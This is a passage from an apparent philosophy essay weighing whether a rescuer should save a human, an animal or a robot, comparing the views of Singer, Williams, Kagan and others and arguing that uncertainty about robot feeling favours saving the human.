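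Jaquet answers a more general version of this objection, that evolution shaped our whole moral sense and so undermines every moral belief. He argues that moral judgement may be part of a general ability to reason, which evolved because it produces true beliefs, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The evidence that tribalism evolved is much stronger than the evidence for a separate moral sense. This is a reasonable defence of moral thinking in general, but it doesn't support a belief that came from picture books.

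The developmental findings thus give some reason to doubt adults' intuitions and about as much reason to doubt children's. To decide between them, we need arguments about what makes a being matter.

### Singer, Williams and Kagan

Peter Singer starts from the principle that similar interests deserve equal weight. If a human and a pig are both starving, their interests in not suffering count equally, even though they need different food. He considers it a prejudice, like racism or sexism, to give the human's suffering extra weight because of species.

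Singer's principle of giving equal weight to similar interests allows some lives to be worth more than others. He holds that a being who is aware of itself and plans for the future usually loses more by dying. He could therefore save a typical human before a pig, though perhaps not before a hundred pigs. Hopster points out that the principle is hard to apply when interests differ in kind. There may be no common scale for comparing a human's interest in finishing a novel with a pig's interest in rooting for food.

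Bernard Williams, in his essay "The Human Prejudice", rejects the comparison with racism. People openly give "It's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, whereas racists usually feel they need a further justification, such as a supposed difference in intelligence. He accepts that humans have no special importance to the universe, but says that nothing else has any either. He argues that our values are human values and include loyalty to other humans.

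Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better without us. He thinks the only question left then is which side you are on. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) uses his question to defend experiments on animals, but applies it to malevolent aliens who attack Earth. That case is much easier because fighting an unjust attacker requires no special loyalty to one's species, whereas Williams's aliens may be in the right.

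The College of Charleston's notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise two good objections to Williams. A human who thinks animals matter equally is also judging from a human point of view, so rejecting human privilege doesn't require taking the universe's point of view. And if putting humans first is a form of group loyalty, we still need to know which group loyalties are acceptable. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against similar criticisms from Singer and Julian Savulescu, including the complaint that Williams underestimates how closely speciesism resembles racism. In *Humans first*, most participants wanted a human rescuer to help humans and a chimpanzee rescuer to help chimpanzees, which matches Williams's view. This shows that the view is familiar, but it doesn't settle which group loyalties are acceptable.

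Shelly Kagan thinks Singer has misdescribed most people. The Uehiro Centre's report of one of his lectures, *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, gives his example of Superman, whom nobody thinks less important for belonging to another species. According to Kagan, we give priority to persons, roughly beings who are rational and aware of themselves over time. Some humans never become persons because of severe brain damage. To include them, Kagan (2016) proposes "modal personism" in *What's wrong with speciesism?*. On this view, a being also gets extra weight if it could have been a person. He isn't confident that anyone can adequately defend the view, but thinks it deserves to be taken seriously.

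The experiments give Kagan's description of ordinary people mixed support. When an alien had to choose between saving a human and saving another equally intelligent alien, most participants told it to flip a coin, as someone who cares about persons might. But about two thirds of American adults saved a human rather than an equally smart monkey, although both could speak and plan for the future. Jaquet (2025) also argues that Kagan's account makes implausible predictions. Personism could still be the right view even if most people don't hold it.

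McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects to the part about what a being could have been. If it covers only those who have lost the potential to become persons, it protects few individuals. If it also covers those who still have that potential, it has implausible consequences for abortion and certain animals. Robots make this worse because, if a person's mind could be run as a program, a computer in a vacuum cleaner might count as something that could have been a person. Giving the vacuum cleaner extra weight for that would be absurd.

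The table shows what each view seems to imply when a human rescuer can save either a typical human or one of three other beings, with lifespan and family ties equal.

| View | Monkey with a human-like mind | Robot that feels but can't plan or reflect | Robot that feels and has a human-like mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Equal claim | Equal suffering counts equally, but the human probably loses more by dying | Equal claim |
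| Williams | Human first | Human first | Human first |
| Kagan | Equal claim | Human first | Equal claim |

On all three views, we should save the human before a robot that feels but can't plan or reflect. The views differ on beings with minds like ours, and so far we know of no monkeys or robots with such minds.

Singer and Kagan also disagree about suffering. Singer holds that a burn is equally bad for the simple robot and a human if it hurts them equally. Kagan has defended the view that the same harm is worse for a typical human than for a lower animal, by appealing to intuitions about certain imagined cases. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, disputes that those intuitions support this view. Kagan argues that Singer relies on intuition too, since only intuition supports treating the line between beings that feel and things that don't as morally important. Hopster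 replies that if it can matter whose pain it is, a racist could claim that white people's pain matters more.

### When one of the two is a robot

Children's greater concern for robots is a poor reason to save them. Children and adults disagree about whether a robot can feel, but not about whether dogs and pigs can. Adults are probably right that shoving a present-day robot doesn't hurt it, so concern for robots declines with age partly because people learn more about them.

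A future robot might really feel, however, and a rescuer may not know whether it does. The rescuer could mistakenly let a human die to save a machine that only displays feeling, and to which nothing bad could have happened. But the rescuer would also wrong a robot that does feel by treating it as mere equipment, for example by leaving it to burn when there was time to save both it and the human.

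In a choice between one robot and one human, uncertainty about whether the robot feels is a reason to save the human. The expected loss from leaving the robot is p × w, where p is again the probability that it feels and w is its weight if it does, with a human's weight set at 1. If w is no more than 1 and p is less than 1, this is always less than the loss from leaving the human. Even someone with no bias towards humans or against robots, who gives a feeling robot full human weight (w = 1) and thinks it 90 per cent likely to feel, should still save the human, because 0.9 is less than 1.

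The case for protecting the robot is stronger when the human has less to lose. Participants lost almost nothing by leaving the pleading Nao switched on, so even a small chance that it was afraid might have been reason enough to leave it on. A company would be in a similar position if it could spare thousands of robots from possible suffering by paying slightly more for its software. In such cases, wrongly denying that a robot has feelings could be a worse mistake than wrongly assuming that it does.

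John Danaher, one of the main defenders of moral standing for robots, thinks we shouldn't demand proof of inner feeling. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), he argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being whose moral standing we already accept, we should accept the robot's standing too. Behaviour is also our main evidence that other people and animals feel. One objection is that engineers can design a robot, unlike a dog, to show pain it doesn't have. Danaher's standard excludes Nao, which makes only a few scripted remarks, but it might admit a robot that imitates us very well and feels nothing. A robot that met the standard would have moral standing, but that wouldn't settle whether we should save it before a human.

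In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021), Kamil Mamak examines what the main accounts of moral standing imply about which a rescuer should save. He adds that current legal systems put human life first, and that some require people to help a human in danger. Someone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot because it seems human could therefore commit a crime. This worries Mamak because stories that humanise a robot make people more reluctant to sacrifice it. He recommends designing robots so that human life keeps its priority.

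This is sound practical advice about today's robots, whose claim to be saved is very doubtful at best. But the law can't settle the moral question, since laws have also ranked some humans below others. If engineers build a robot that certainly has a mind like ours, Singer and Kagan would say the law should change, while Williams could say it should stay as it is.

Joanna Bryson would prefer that nobody face this choice. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that people decide what robots are like and what place robots have in society. It may be possible to build AI systems that have a moral claim on us, but she thinks this would be wrong because they would compete with humans for concern and resources. On her view, manufacturers should build machines that people can leave in a fire without wronging anyone.

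Her proposal would prevent the dilemma if every manufacturer followed it and could tell whether its robots felt anything, but no agreed test for this exists yet. If a company built a feeling robot anyway, the company's wrongdoing wouldn't reduce the robot's claim to be saved. Similarly, a child whose parents had a duty not to conceive it has the same claim to rescue as any other child.
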